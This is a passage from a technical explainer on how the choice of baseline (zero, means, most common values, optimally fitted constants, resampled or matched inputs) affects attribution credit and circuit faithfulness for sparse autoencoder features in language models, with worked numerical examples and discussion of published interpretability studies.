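If we hold the error at 1 while $f$ goes to zero, the metric at the baseline is 4, and the feature gets the whole change of 8. If we treat the error as a separate node and move it to zero together with the feature, the metric at the baseline is 0. The feature then gets 2 × 3.5 = 7 and the error gets 1 × 5 = 5. We could also replace the activation with its reconstruction and leave out the error, but then the metric being explained is only 6.

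| Treatment of the error | Observed metric | Metric at baseline | Credit to feature | Credit to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held at its observed value | 12 | 4 | 8 | – |
| Moved to zero as a node | 12 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Left out | 6 | 0 | 6 | – |

Completeness holds in every row, but the feature's credit changes because the term $fe$ depends on both the feature and the error. If the error is held fixed, the feature gets the whole term. If both move, they split it equally between them. If the error is left out, the term disappears.

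Holding the error fixed ensures that only the features change, but the error carries information about the input, so the baseline does too. If the error alone makes the model favour the right answer, little is left to attribute to the features. The baseline also differs between inputs, because each input has its own error.

When Marks and colleagues have only single inputs, they set the error nodes to zero along with the features. Zero is a natural value for the error too, since the error averages zero when $b$ is optimal. The credit assigned to the error then shows how much of the output the features fail to account for. Marks and colleagues noticed that better SAEs generally gave circuits with a smaller share of the effect on error nodes, and suggested using that share to measure SAE quality.

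An SAE's error can account for a large share of the model's output even when the error looks small. Marks and colleagues' SAE for the residual stream at one layer of Pythia-70M explained 96% of the variance, yet substituting its reconstruction raised the model's loss (the average negative log probability of the correct next token) by 0.58. One of their attention SAEs explained only 83%, but the loss rose by just 0.01, probably because a single layer's attention output matters much less than the whole residual stream. Removing the residual-stream errors from their agreement circuits severely reduced performance.

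Variance explained is an even worse guide when a model has the enormous activations that Delisle and Tan studied. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. For a model like that, I would want to see how much of the output is attributed to the SAE's error before trusting what is attributed to its features.

Marks and colleagues treat the error as a constant when they compute the features' gradients. The error is calculated by subtracting the reconstruction from the activation. If the software differentiated through that subtraction, raising a feature would raise the reconstruction and lower the error by the same amount, so every feature would appear to have a gradient of zero.

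### Scoring and testing with the same zero

Another advantage of zero is that the same replacement can be used both to score features and to test those scores. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) uses zero for both in a benchmark that measures how many connections between the features of two SAEs a model needs to keep its output. Most of the experiments use a 216,000-parameter transformer trained on Shakespeare, and a further check uses GPT-2 Small.

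To score the connections into one downstream feature, they use its activation as the metric. They decode the upstream features, leaving out the upstream error as in the last row of the table above, then run the part of the model between the two SAEs and encode the result. They compute each upstream feature's credit using integrated gradients from zero, with five points per path. They then rank each connection by the root mean square of its credits over 576 samples. Squaring the credits keeps positive and negative values from cancelling but discards the sign.

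The test keeps only the highest-ranked connections. When computing a downstream feature, it sets to zero every upstream feature without a remaining connection to that feature. It then measures how far the model's output distribution moves from the original. The ranking and the test therefore both use zero as the replacement value.

However, their statement of completeness omits a term. It equates the sum of the credits with the downstream feature's activation, which is correct only if that feature is zero when all the upstream features are zero. Suppose a downstream feature's activation is 2 on some input and would be 1.5 if every upstream feature were zero. The credits then sum to 0.5. The other 1.5 comes from the biases, and no connection gets credit for it.

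Fillingham and colleagues found that rescoring the connections on a different random sample gave virtually identical results. This rules out sampling noise as a serious problem, but both runs used zero as the baseline, so the agreement isn't evidence that another baseline would produce the same ranking.

Hanna and Mueller also used zero both to score features and to ablate everything outside the circuit. Using the same baseline in both steps did not make their circuits faithful, though the steps matched only partly because the metric changed from a difference in probabilities to a difference in logits. On a faithfulness scale with the all-zero model at the bottom instead of the mean-ablated one, their two Pythia-70M circuits scored 0.20 and 3.48, and their Gemma-2-2B circuits scored 0.07 and 0.23. They suggest that the circuit that scored 3.48 had probably left out many features that push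 toward the other reading. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B, far more than they could annotate by hand.

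## A mean or another fixed value as the baseline

Using a mean as the baseline requires choosing which data to average over. A feature's mean could come from general web text, from prompts for the task under study, or from counterfactual versions of those prompts. It could cover every token or only one position in the prompt. The choice affects which features get credit, because a feature whose observed value equals its mean gets none.

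Suppose a model completes short Python sessions that define a dictionary of names and ages and then look up one name. The next token is an age if the name is in the dictionary. Otherwise it is "Traceback", the first word of Python's error message. We want to explain the output on a prompt where the name is present. In this invented example, three features are active on the last token, a closing bracket:

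- The *Python* feature is 5 on every token of every prompt.
- The *lookup* feature is 3 on the last token of every prompt and zero elsewhere.
- The *found* feature is 4 on the last token if the name is present, which is true of half the prompts, and zero otherwise.

Each prompt has 30 tokens. On web text, the Python feature is active on 2% of tokens and the other two on 0.1%, at the same strengths as in these prompts. The table shows each feature's observed value minus its mean.

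| Data behind the mean | Python | Lookup | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 4.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Task prompts, all tokens | 0 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Task prompts, last token | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Prompts with the name missing, last token | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A feature's credit is the difference between its activation and its baseline value, times its average slope. All three features are rare on web text, so the web mean gives them nearly the same credits as a baseline of zero would. Averaging over the task prompts makes the Python feature part of the baseline, so it gets little credit. Averaging over only the last tokens of those prompts does the same to the lookup feature.

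### Features that are constant across a task

Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, studied a real version of this dictionary task. They placed four SAEs in the residual stream, about ten layers apart, and trained a mask to select which features to keep. They replaced each feature the mask left out with its mean at that token position across the task prompts.

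When a reader asked about zero ablation, the researchers replied that they wanted circuits to contain only what changes between examples. Every prompt in the code task is Python, so its circuit doesn't need "is python" features. With zero ablation, a circuit would have to include every feature the task depends on.

The approach worked well for their question of how the model chooses between a value and an error. The circuit relied heavily on features that respond to any repeated token, not only to a repeated key. This suggested that the model would fail if the names were the dictionary's values instead of its keys and the code then looked up a name. The correct continuation of their example is "Traceback", but the model gave it a probability of only 8% and gave 66% to "1", the start of a number.

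We can write down what the mean removes if the metric is linear in the features on each prompt. Let $s$ be a feature's slope, which may differ between prompts, and let a bar denote an average over the task's prompts. The feature's average credit is then

$$\text{from zero: } \overline{f s} = \bar f\,\bar s + \text{Cov}(f, s) \qquad\qquad \text{from the mean: } \text{Cov}(f, s)$$

The Python feature never varies, so its covariance with anything is zero, and a mean baseline leaves it with no credit.

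A feature's covariance is also zero if its slope is the same on every prompt, however much the feature varies. For example, if the metric is always the logit of an age minus the logit of "Traceback", the found feature gets positive credit when the name is present and equally large negative credit when it is missing, so the average is zero. Caples and colleagues used the correct answer's logit minus the incorrect answer's. With that metric, the slope changes sign when the correct answer changes, so the credits don't cancel.

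### When a task mean hides the answer

The Python feature is a large part of why the model produced "Traceback" and not an ordinary English word, but a task mean gives it zero attribution. Similarly, if a classifier relied on a worrying property that every text in our sample shared, a mean over that sample would hide that reliance.

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-1 2B prompts with several examples of a simple task, such as "hot → cold" for antonyms, and looked for the features that indicate which task to perform. An antonym feature should be about equally active on every antonym prompt, so a baseline averaged over those prompts would have given it little credit. A mean over prompts for many different tasks would have given it more. In their evaluation they used zero ablation, which they considered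 a better match for sparse features.

The same problem may affect *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, a small experiment on Gemma-2-2B. Zeroing an attention head sharply reduced the activation of a feature that detects repetition, but mean ablation did not. The mean came from probe prompts that all contained a repetition, so it could contain part of the repetition signal.

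A mean over counterfactual prompts can give credit to a feature that gets little under the task mean. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". One name appears twice in every prompt, so a feature for "some name is repeated" stays close to its task mean and gets little credit. The counterfactual prompts use names that are all different. The feature should be inactive on them, so it gets credit when their mean is the baseline.

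### Means for each position

A separate mean for each position makes sense only if the position has the same role in every prompt. Caples and colleagues used templates that guaranteed this. They thought that without templates they would have to use zero ablation and find one circuit for all positions.

A single mean over all tokens can always be used as the baseline, but it averages together tokens with different roles. We could instead compute one mean per role. Kharlapenko and colleagues sorted the tokens of their prompts into inputs, arrows, outputs and a few other types to add up each feature's effects by type, and the same sorting would work for means.

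Even with templates, a position mean can retain the prompt information it is meant to remove. Li and Janson's prompts varied in length, and at the last position of the longest prompt, the mean would be that prompt's own activation. Using it as the baseline would give every feature at that position zero credit. They avoided this by pooling all the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

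Estimating the mean of a rare feature takes a lot of data. If a feature is active on one token in 100,000, it will probably never be active at a given position in a sample of 20,000 prompts. Its estimated mean is then zero, so for that feature the mean baseline is the same as a zero baseline.

### What a mean does to sparse scores

Suppose a feature's activation is 10 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest. Its mean is 0.1, a value it never takes. In a JumpReLU SAE, 0.1 may be below the feature's threshold, so the encoder could not produce it. If every feature is set to its mean, all the features that are ever active are slightly active at once.

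The effect on the rest of the model is less strange than this sounds. As the formula for the best bias in the previous section implies, setting all the features to their means produces the mean activation, provided that the SAE error averages zero. The later layers therefore receive the same vector as if we had mean-ablated the whole activation without an SAE, and the SAE affects only how we divide the credit. (The mean activation may itself be off-distribution, which is a separate objection.)

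The problems arise when we divide the credit among features. With a slope of 1, the feature in the example gets a credit of 9.9 when it is active and −0.1 when it isn't. One credit of −0.1 is easy to ignore, but an SAE has tens of thousands of inactive features on any token. If 30,000 of them each get a credit of 0.001, any sensible threshold will drop them all, yet together they account for 30 units, as much as three strongly active features. Positive and negative credits will partly cancel in practice, but we can't assume they cancel completely.

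The credits of a few top features may therefore add up to much more or less than the total change in the metric. Scoring only the active features would make the list sparse again, but the credits would no longer satisfy completeness. We would also stop crediting absent inhibitors, and being able to credit them is a main reason to prefer a mean over zero.

An average is not necessarily a neutral baseline. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025) argue in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* that constant, averaged and blurred image baselines all introduce assumptions about color, texture or frequency that don't match the model's behavior.

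### The most common value

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value. They hypothesize that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it and moves away from that default when something relevant appears. If so, ablating the neuron removes its information and also adds noise that grows with the distance between the replacement value and the default.

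The mean can be a poor estimate of the default. In a plot of one neuron from the language model RoBERTa, the distribution of activations has two peaks, neither at zero. For a neuron like that, the mean can fall between the peaks, at a value the neuron seldom takes.

The method finds the peak by sorting a neuron's activations into bins of equal width and taking the midpoint of the fullest bin. In tests on attention neurons in three language models and an image model, it did the least damage in most comparisons. The tests did not include SAE features.

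For a typical SAE feature, the most common value is zero, so peak ablation is the same as zero ablation. (We should use exactly zero, since the midpoint of the lowest histogram bin is slightly higher.) The two methods differ for features that are almost always active. The always-active feature in the previous section, which was 11 on the input, got a credit of 22 from a baseline of zero. If its most common value is 10, the peak baseline reduces this credit to 2. Peak values could therefore give rare features a baseline of zero and always-active features a baseline near their usual value, without giving credit to thousands of inactive features.

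However, the peak can depend on the bin width. Suppose a feature is zero on 30% of tokens and spread evenly between 5 and 10 on the rest. With bins of width 1, the bin containing zero is the fullest, because each active bin holds only 14% of tokens. With bins of width 5, one bin holds all of the active 70%, and the peak moves to 7.5.

### The value that does the least damage

Li and Janson's optimal ablation chooses the constant that changes the model's predictions least, averaged over the task's prompts:

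$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$, $M(x; a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ is the loss, in this case KL divergence. The loss compares the ablated model's predictions with the original model's, not with the correct answers. There is no formula for $a^*$, so the search starts from the task mean and improves it by gradient descent.

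Their argument starts from how well the model could have done without the component. Replacing the component can hurt performance in two ways, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing adds false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or as one unlike any it has seen.

Suppose only one component of a model carries information about which of two equally likely answers is right. Without this information, the model should give each answer a probability of 1/2, and the resulting loss of log 2, or about 0.69, measures how much the information helped. If we instead insert the component's value from an input where the other answer is right, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1. The loss is then infinite and doesn't measure how much the information helped.

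Any replacement that doesn't depend on the input deletes all of the component's information about it. If one such replacement raises the loss more than another, Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing. The optimal constant is chosen to minimize the loss, so it has the least excess. Zero and the mean are particular constants, and resampling from unrelated inputs averages the loss over many values, so none of them can give a lower loss than the optimal constant.

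The optimal constant $a^*$ is the mean if the output is linear in the component, with coefficients that don't depend on the component's value, and the loss is squared error. A different loss can give a different constant. For the feature that is 10 on 1% of tokens and zero otherwise, squared error gives the mean, 0.1, but absolute error gives the median, which is zero.

### Does a fitted constant understate importance?

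One objection is that choosing a value to minimise the damage will make components look unimportant. Some of this follows from the question being asked. A component that is constant across the task, such as "This is Python", has no measured importance because the best replacement is its usual value. The same happens with a task mean.

The balance of the data matters too. Suppose the component above chooses between two answers, but one of them is right on 90% of prompts. The best constant makes the model give that answer a probability of 0.9, and the average loss is

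$$-0.9 \log 0.9 - 0.1 \log 0.1 \approx 0.33$$

With balanced prompts it was 0.69. The component has the same function in both cases but looks less than half as important in the unbalanced data.

A more serious concern is that the fitted value could trigger a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. If that mechanism also produced the right answer, the loss would be low even though the original model relied on the component. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility, particularly where several mechanisms lead to the same answer, but they consider it unlikely for complex tasks because a model that kept many unused mechanisms would waste capacity.

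"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" reports, in support of its method, that circuits found by hand perform nearly as well as the best circuits of the same size under optimal ablation, but much worse than the best under other replacements. The other methods may exaggerate the damage from removing components. But the constants fitted by optimal ablation may also compensate for components the circuits lack, so the result doesn't settle whether optimal ablation is more accurate.

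With path-based credit, choosing a baseline that keeps the model's predictions close to the originals often leaves a smaller difference for the credits to add up to.

SAE features add another difficulty. Li and Janson tested attention heads, MLP blocks and the connections between them. If we instead fit constants for all of an SAE's features at once, the loss depends only on the activation vector the constants decode to. An SAE has many more features than the vector has coordinates, so many sets of constants give exactly the same vector and the same loss, but can still give the features different credits.

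For example, let three features have directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and let the metric be the sum of the two coordinates. The constants $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, \sqrt{2})$ both decode to the vector $(1, 1)$. For an input with features $(3, 3, 0)$, they give these credits:

| Constants | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 0)$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
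| $(0, 0, \sqrt{2})$ | 3 | 3 | −2 | 4 |

Minimising the loss can't determine which row to use, so we would need an additional rule, such as preferring the constants with the fewest nonzero values. Fitting one feature at a time avoids the ambiguity but requires a separate optimisation for each of tens of thousands of features, and the results would not form a single joint baseline.

### Scoring with one baseline and testing with another

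The baseline that selects a circuit need not be the one that tests it. Suppose the metric is $PK$, where $P$ is 1 on every prompt and $K$ is 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the others. On a prompt where both are 1, a zero baseline gives each feature a credit of 1/2, so both enter the circuit. A mean baseline gives credit only to $K$. We can then measure the faithfulness of each circuit with the remaining features set to zero or to their means:

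| Baseline used for scoring | Circuit | Faithfulness, rest at zero | Faithfulness, rest at mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $P$ and $K$ | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | $K$ | 0 | 1 |

The circuit chosen with the mean fails the zero test completely, because that test removes a constant feature that the scoring treated as background. The circuit chosen with zero passes both tests but is larger than the mean test requires.

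For their agreement circuits, Marks and colleagues used partner sentences as the baseline when scoring features, but tested the circuits with a separate mean for each position. They measured faithfulness only on these paired sentences, so their results are not evidence about the circuits they scored with a zero baseline.

Even on the paired data, the two baselines give some features different scores. If half the sentences have singular subjects, a feature that responds only to singular subjects has a mean halfway between its values on the two sentences of a pair. The mean baseline halves the difference for every such feature, so their ranking may not change much. But a feature for the topic of the sentence has the same value in both sentences, so the paired baseline gives it a score of zero and it is left out of the circuit. The faithfulness test then replaces its value with an average over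 other topics. If the model's output depends on that feature, faithfulness falls, even though the scores were correct for the comparison between paired sentences.

Mismatched baselines can also distort comparisons between methods. Li and Janson tested two circuit-finding methods that can't use optimal ablation, because the best constants change with every candidate circuit. They therefore ran these methods with counterfactual values but scored the resulting circuits with optimal ablation. Their own method could fit its constants while it searched, which gave it an advantage in that test.

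Faithfulness scores are also hard to compare between studies, because they measure performance relative to a fully ablated model. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that circuits of 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of 0.6, which they describe as matching the more complex cases in Marks and colleagues' work. But Kharlapenko and colleagues ablate features by setting them to zero, while Marks and colleagues set them to task means, which still give the model information about the task. The same score can therefore represent different amounts of recovered behavior.

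## Activations from other inputs as the baseline

We can use the features' activations on other inputs as the baseline, instead of a fixed value such as zero or the mean. The choice of those inputs determines how much of the original input the comparison holds constant.

| Source of the baseline | What it preserves | What the credit measures |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature drawn separately from its own past values | How often and how strongly each feature is active | The effect of having these features and not an arbitrary mixture |
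| A whole activation vector from a random input | The above, and which features occur together | The difference from a typical input |
| Active features only, each drawn from its own positive values | Which features are active on the original input | The effect of their particular strengths |
| All activations from a matched input | Everything that doesn't depend on the property under study | The effect of that property |

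### Drawing features separately or together

When we draw each feature's value separately, each value is realistic but the combination may not be. Suppose an SAE has many rare features, exactly 64 of which are active on every token. With separate draws, the number of active features averages 64 but has a standard deviation of about 8, so baselines with 75 active features are common. A baseline may also pair a feature for French prose with one for Python code.

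Copying the whole vector from one random input avoids both problems, but the baseline is a real activation only if we copy the SAE error too. If we keep the error at its observed value, later layers receive one input's features plus another input's error.

Even with a realistic baseline, replacing only some features mixes values from two inputs. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between filling in the removed features with baseline values, regardless of the features we keep, and sampling values that are likely given the kept features. The two methods agree only when the features are independent.

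The second method can credit features that the model doesn't use, even though it sounds more realistic. Suppose two features are always equal, both 1 on half of inputs and both 0 on the rest, and the metric is $f_1$. On an input where both are 1, the metric is 0.5 above average. If we ignore the correlation and average over the orders of switching, $f_1$ gets all 0.5. If we respect the correlation, we can infer that $f_1$ is 1 from $f_2$ being 1, so each feature gets 0.25. To find out what the model uses, we have to accept some unrealistic combinations of feature values.

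### Resampling only the active features

Delisle and Tan ablated SAE features one at a time with three sampling rules, using 16 draws per feature. The least restrictive rule draws from all of a feature's recorded values, including zeros. The second is the active-only rule from the last row of the worked example. The most restrictive rule also matches the token's position. The first two positions each have their own group, later groups cover increasingly wide ranges, and the last group covers position 64 onward. If a group has fewer than 32 positive values for a feature, the rule draws from all of that feature's positive values.

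Position matters because the enormous activations described earlier often occur on the first token. If positions aren't matched, a feature on an ordinary token could receive a value it has only at the start of a text. The choice of rule strongly affected whether separately trained SAEs agreed on the most important features.

Drawing only positive values also guarantees that a JumpReLU feature never lands between zero and its threshold. But if the slope $s$ is constant, the average credit is

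$$s\,(f_i - \text{the feature's average when active})$$

so a feature at its usual strength gets no credit, even if the output depends on its being there. This makes the method more useful for features that are nearly always active, where only the strength varies, than for rare ones.

### Expected gradients

Comparing an input with one random input tells us as much about the random input as about the original. The usual solution is to average over many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, defined expected gradients as the average of integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data:

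$$\text{credit}_i = \mathbb{E}_{f',\,\alpha}\left[(f_i - f'_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\big(f' + \alpha(f - f')\big)\right]$$

Computing this exactly would require a full path for every baseline. Because the formula is one average over both the baseline $f'$ and the position $\alpha$ along the path, we can estimate it with less computation by sampling both together. For each draw, we take the baseline from a random input in the data, pick a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and multiply the slope at that point by the difference from the baseline. The average of these products estimates the credit. Each draw requires one gradient computation, which covers all the features at once.

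The credits sum to the metric on this input minus the metric's average over the baselines. This holds only approximately with a finite number of draws.

Erion and colleagues developed the method partly to penalize undesirable attributions during training. One draw per training step was enough because the errors averaged out over many steps. Explaining a single prediction requires many draws for the same input. They used 100 for attribution maps of small images.

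They also compared expected gradients with ordinary integrated gradients on 18 tests with synthetic data. Expected gradients scored higher on 17, but usually only slightly. In a typical test, expected gradients scored 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67 and plain gradients 0.10. The tests filled in missing features with means, resampled values or imputed values, which may favor a baseline taken from the data.

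Erion and colleagues present expected gradients as a way to avoid an arbitrary baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that we have to choose a distribution of baselines instead. Averaging over baselines from web text can give different credits than averaging over baselines from prompts for one task, for the same reasons that the two mean baselines can.

Averaging also changes which difference the credits explain. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes an analyst who wants to know why a forecast differs from the previous one. If every draw is the previous run's input, the method reduces to integrated gradients and explains that difference. With a broader distribution, the credits explain the gap between the forecast and an average forecast instead of the difference the analyst asked about.

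Still, averaging is useful when there is no strong reason to prefer one baseline. Anh (2025) argues that no baseline works well for every input and that averaging limits the effect of a poor one. *FRInGe* (2026) describes alternatives that weight the candidate baselines or deliberately construct a set of them.

### How many draws are needed

If the credit from one draw has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average over $n$ draws has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For sparse features, the number of draws we need depends heavily on whether the feature is active on the input we are explaining.

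Suppose a feature is active on 1% of inputs, always at the same strength, and affects the output linearly. If it is active on the input being explained, it gets the same credit under 99% of baselines and none under the rest. The average credit over 100 randomly drawn baselines then has a standard error of about 1% of that credit.

If the feature is inactive on our input, it gets credit only from the 1% of baselines where it is active. A sample of 100 baselines has a 37% chance of including none of these, and the standard error of the estimated credit is about as large as the credit. Reducing the error to 10% of the credit takes about 9,900 draws. So 100 draws may be enough to rank the active features, but they provide almost no information about a rare inhibitor that is inactive on our input.

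If the feature's slope hardly varies, we can take a shortcut and multiply its average slope by the difference between its activation and its mean activation. We can estimate the mean from much more text because computing it doesn't require gradients.

Occasional extreme baselines are another source of noise. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan classed 1.4% of tokens as having unusually large activations. If we sample tokens at random, about one in five sets of 16 draws contains at least one of these tokens, which could dominate the average. Matching positions helps if these tokens are mostly at the start of the text.

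### When credits cancel

Large positive and negative credits can nearly cancel when averaged across baselines, as they did for the hour of the day in Merrick and Taly's bicycle model. The factor $(f_i - f'_i)$ is positive when the baseline value is lower than the observed one and negative when it is higher, so cancellation is most likely for a feature with a middling value.

This is less of a problem for rare SAE features than for features that are active on most inputs. When a rare feature is active, its value is above nearly every baseline, and when it is inactive, its value is zero, so no baseline can be lower.

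Interactions can also cause cancellation by changing the sign of the slope. For example, if the metric is $f_1(f_2 - f_3)$ and the input has only $f_1$ active, at 1, the credit for $f_1$ is +1 against a baseline with only $f_2$ active, at 2, and −1 against a baseline with only $f_3$ active, at 2. Averaging the absolute credits would reveal the effect, but absolute credits don't sum to the change in the metric.

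### Is the mean a cheap version of resampling?

Researchers disagree about whether mean ablation has a purpose of its own. Some regard it as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute, since one run at the average activations replaces many runs whose results would be averaged. Others reply that resampling often uses a single draw, which takes no more compute than mean ablation and pushes the model toward one particular wrong output.

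Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Suppose a model chooses among ten cities. A landmark activates its city's feature at 1, which adds 4 to that city's logit. Baseline prompts mention landmarks in the ten cities equally often. The table shows how much higher the metric is on the Colosseum prompt than at each baseline.

| Baseline | Logit of "Rome" minus logit of "Paris" | Log probability of "Rome" |
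|---|---|---|
| One draw, landmark in Rome | 0 | 0 |
| One draw, landmark in Paris | 8 | 4 |
| One draw, landmark in another city | 4 | 4 |
| Average over all draws | 4 | 3.6 |
| Mean activations | 4 | 2.15 |

The objection to using a single draw as the baseline is right for the logit difference. Drawing a Paris landmark doubles the total attribution, because half of the change comes from removing evidence for Paris. Averaging the attributions over many draws corrects this, and using the mean activations gives the same answer with only one baseline.

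For the log probability, the mean doesn't approximate draws from other inputs well. With the mean, the model gives every city a probability of 10%, whereas a draw from another city makes it 86% confident in a wrong answer. Li and Janson call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing, and taking more draws doesn't remove the difference. I would choose between the two methods based on this difference, rather than use the mean as a shortcut.

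### Choosing a matched input

A matched counterfactual deliberately pushes the model toward a particular wrong output. Activations on the Colosseum prompt reflect its language and landmark, among other things. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that an Italian version of the prompt isolates the language, while "The Louvre is in" isolates the landmark.

Small differences between counterfactuals can matter. Heimersheim and Nanda consider several for a prompt in which John and Mary go to a store and John then hands some milk to someone, so that the next word should be "Mary":

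| Names in the counterfactual | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Alice and Mary … Alice | The identity of the repeated name |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which person receives the milk, by name and position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The recipient's name, with the position unchanged |
| John and Mary … Alice | The fact that a name is repeated |

They recommend narrow changes for exploring what each component does, and wide ones that vary every relevant property for confirming a proposed circuit.

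The method needs aligned prompts because we subtract activations token by token. If the counterfactual has an extra token near the start, every later comparison is between different words. Delisle and Tan built 32,000 subject–verb agreement prompts from templates and kept only pairs with equal numbers of tokens and corresponding words in the same positions. They gave each prompt two counterfactuals. The first switched the subject between singular and plural, which changes the correct verb form. The second did the same to a distracting noun, which should not affect the verb, and so helps to distinguish features for the subject's number from features for any noun's number.

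For free-form text, there may be no obvious partner, or several that isolate different things.

### What a matched input leaves out

Features that are equally active on both prompts receive no attribution, as in the agreement experiments. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with the same phrase about Joe Biden. This comparison can find components that distinguish the two people, but not those that detect a political leader or establish that the answer should be a country, which the model may also need to answer "Germany".

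Activations before the first changed word also get zero attribution. In the language models discussed here, an activation depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so these activations are identical in the two prompts.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Subramani choose partners differently for each task. They pair an addition problem with another random problem in the same format. For a logical expression, they change one element so that its truth value flips. For multiple-choice science questions, they reorder the answers so that a different letter is correct. If the question comes before the answers, as it usually does, features on the question itself, including those for its scientific topic, can't receive any attribution, so the resulting circuit reflects finding the right letter more than knowing the science.

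Their experiment on sparse features shows how much can remain after this filtering. They used Gemma-2-2B with a JumpReLU SAE on the residual stream after each of its 26 layers, giving 425,984 features in total. They chose SAEs with close to 100 active features per token and held the SAE error at its value on the original prompt. This error accounted for 6% of the variance at the first layer and 53% at layer 22.

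Only features whose activations differed between the two prompts could get a nonzero score. That still left about 10,700 to 31,100 features per example, or 2.5% to 7.3% of the total. With 26 SAEs, a single token has about 2,600 active features, and changing one word can alter the features on every later token. Even the top 10% of these scored features is more than 1,000 per example, too many to interpret by hand.

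Some of these features also do not represent the property that the prompts were meant to isolate. In a task where the model must work out who receives an object, Li and Subramani found 256 features that were in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. Setting all 256 to zero left accuracy at 100%, but setting each example's own top 10% to zero reduced the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. The template is the same in both prompts, so its features can only have received scores because changing a name also changed their activations.

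### Causes that a counterfactual misses

A feature can help produce an output and still get no credit because another feature would have produced the same output without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

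His example for a neural network has one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, and both raise the prediction of country names. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be features that detect these terms, both with activation 1, and let the metric be $\min(1, f_1 + f_2)$. Setting either feature to zero leaves the metric at 1.

Path-based credit can solve this problem, but only with a suitable baseline. If both features start at zero, the metric rises over the first half of the path and then stays at 1, so each gets a credit of 1/2. But a counterfactual that removes the geographical terms and keeps the political ones changes only $f_1$. The metric is then 1 along the whole path, so neither feature gets any credit. A closely matched prompt is more likely to fail this way, because it is designed to change as little as possible.

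Sometimes one component is a backup for another and contributes only when the main one is missing. Mueller notes that removing components one at a time can find the main component but not the backup. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, one study found that backups replaced about 70% of the lost effect, which leaves 30% visible. We can represent this by

$$m = f_1 + 0.7\,f_2\,(1 - f_1)$$

with both features at 1. Removing $f_1$ alone lowers the metric by 0.3, and removing $f_2$ alone does nothing. Integrated gradients from zero gives them 0.65 and 0.35. It detects the backup, but it also credits $f_2$ on an input where $f_1$ fully suppresses its effect. Whether that is right depends on whether we want to know what produced this output or what could have produced it.

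Mueller recommends both removing active components and adding components to inputs where they are inactive. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly recommend patching in both directions between the original and the counterfactual. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, adding one to the counterfactual restores the answer, even though removing only one from the original doesn't change it.

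For path-based credit, however, swapping the two inputs only changes the sign of every credit. The straight line between them is the same in both directions, so the average slopes along it don't change. We need different counterfactuals, which in the example above are an input without the geographical terms, one without the political terms, and one without either. Of these three, only the input without either set of terms reveals the two causes.

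It's unclear how often this matters. Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had documented backup components in language models, but not components that were active at the same time and fully redundant. He expected that when an output has several causes, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. But he rejected the argument that we can therefore tolerate missing a few causes. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, counterfactuals will systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

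## Computing the credit and checking the result

Once we have chosen a baseline, we can compute integrated gradients for one layer's SAE features in six steps:

1. Run the model on the input and store the feature activations $f$ and the SAE error at every token.
2. Get the baseline activations $f'$. These may be zeros, stored means, or the features from a run on another input.
3. Choose $N$ values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For each one, set the features to $f' + \alpha(f - f')$, decode them, add the error, and run the rest of the model.
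4. Compute the metric each time and backpropagate to find its slope with respect to every feature.
5. Average the $N$ slopes for each feature and multiply by $f_i - f'_i$.
6. Combine the credits across tokens and examples.

All the features in a layer can share the same $N$ runs, but features in different layers need separate runs because changing layer 7 also changes layer 8. The compute required therefore grows with both the number of steps and the number of stages that feed into one another, as Marks and colleagues point out. Their SAEs for Pythia-70M form 13 such stages, one for the embeddings and two for each of the six layers, since a layer's attention and MLP don't affect each other. Ten steps per stage would take 130 forward and backward passes, compared with three passes for attribution patching.

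When one backward pass covers several layers, treating the SAE error as a constant gives the right slopes for each layer's features but blocks part of the gradient to earlier layers. Marks and colleagues fix this by copying the gradient at the rebuilt activation to the original activation. The two activations are equal, so this restores the correct gradient.

### Adding up over tokens and examples

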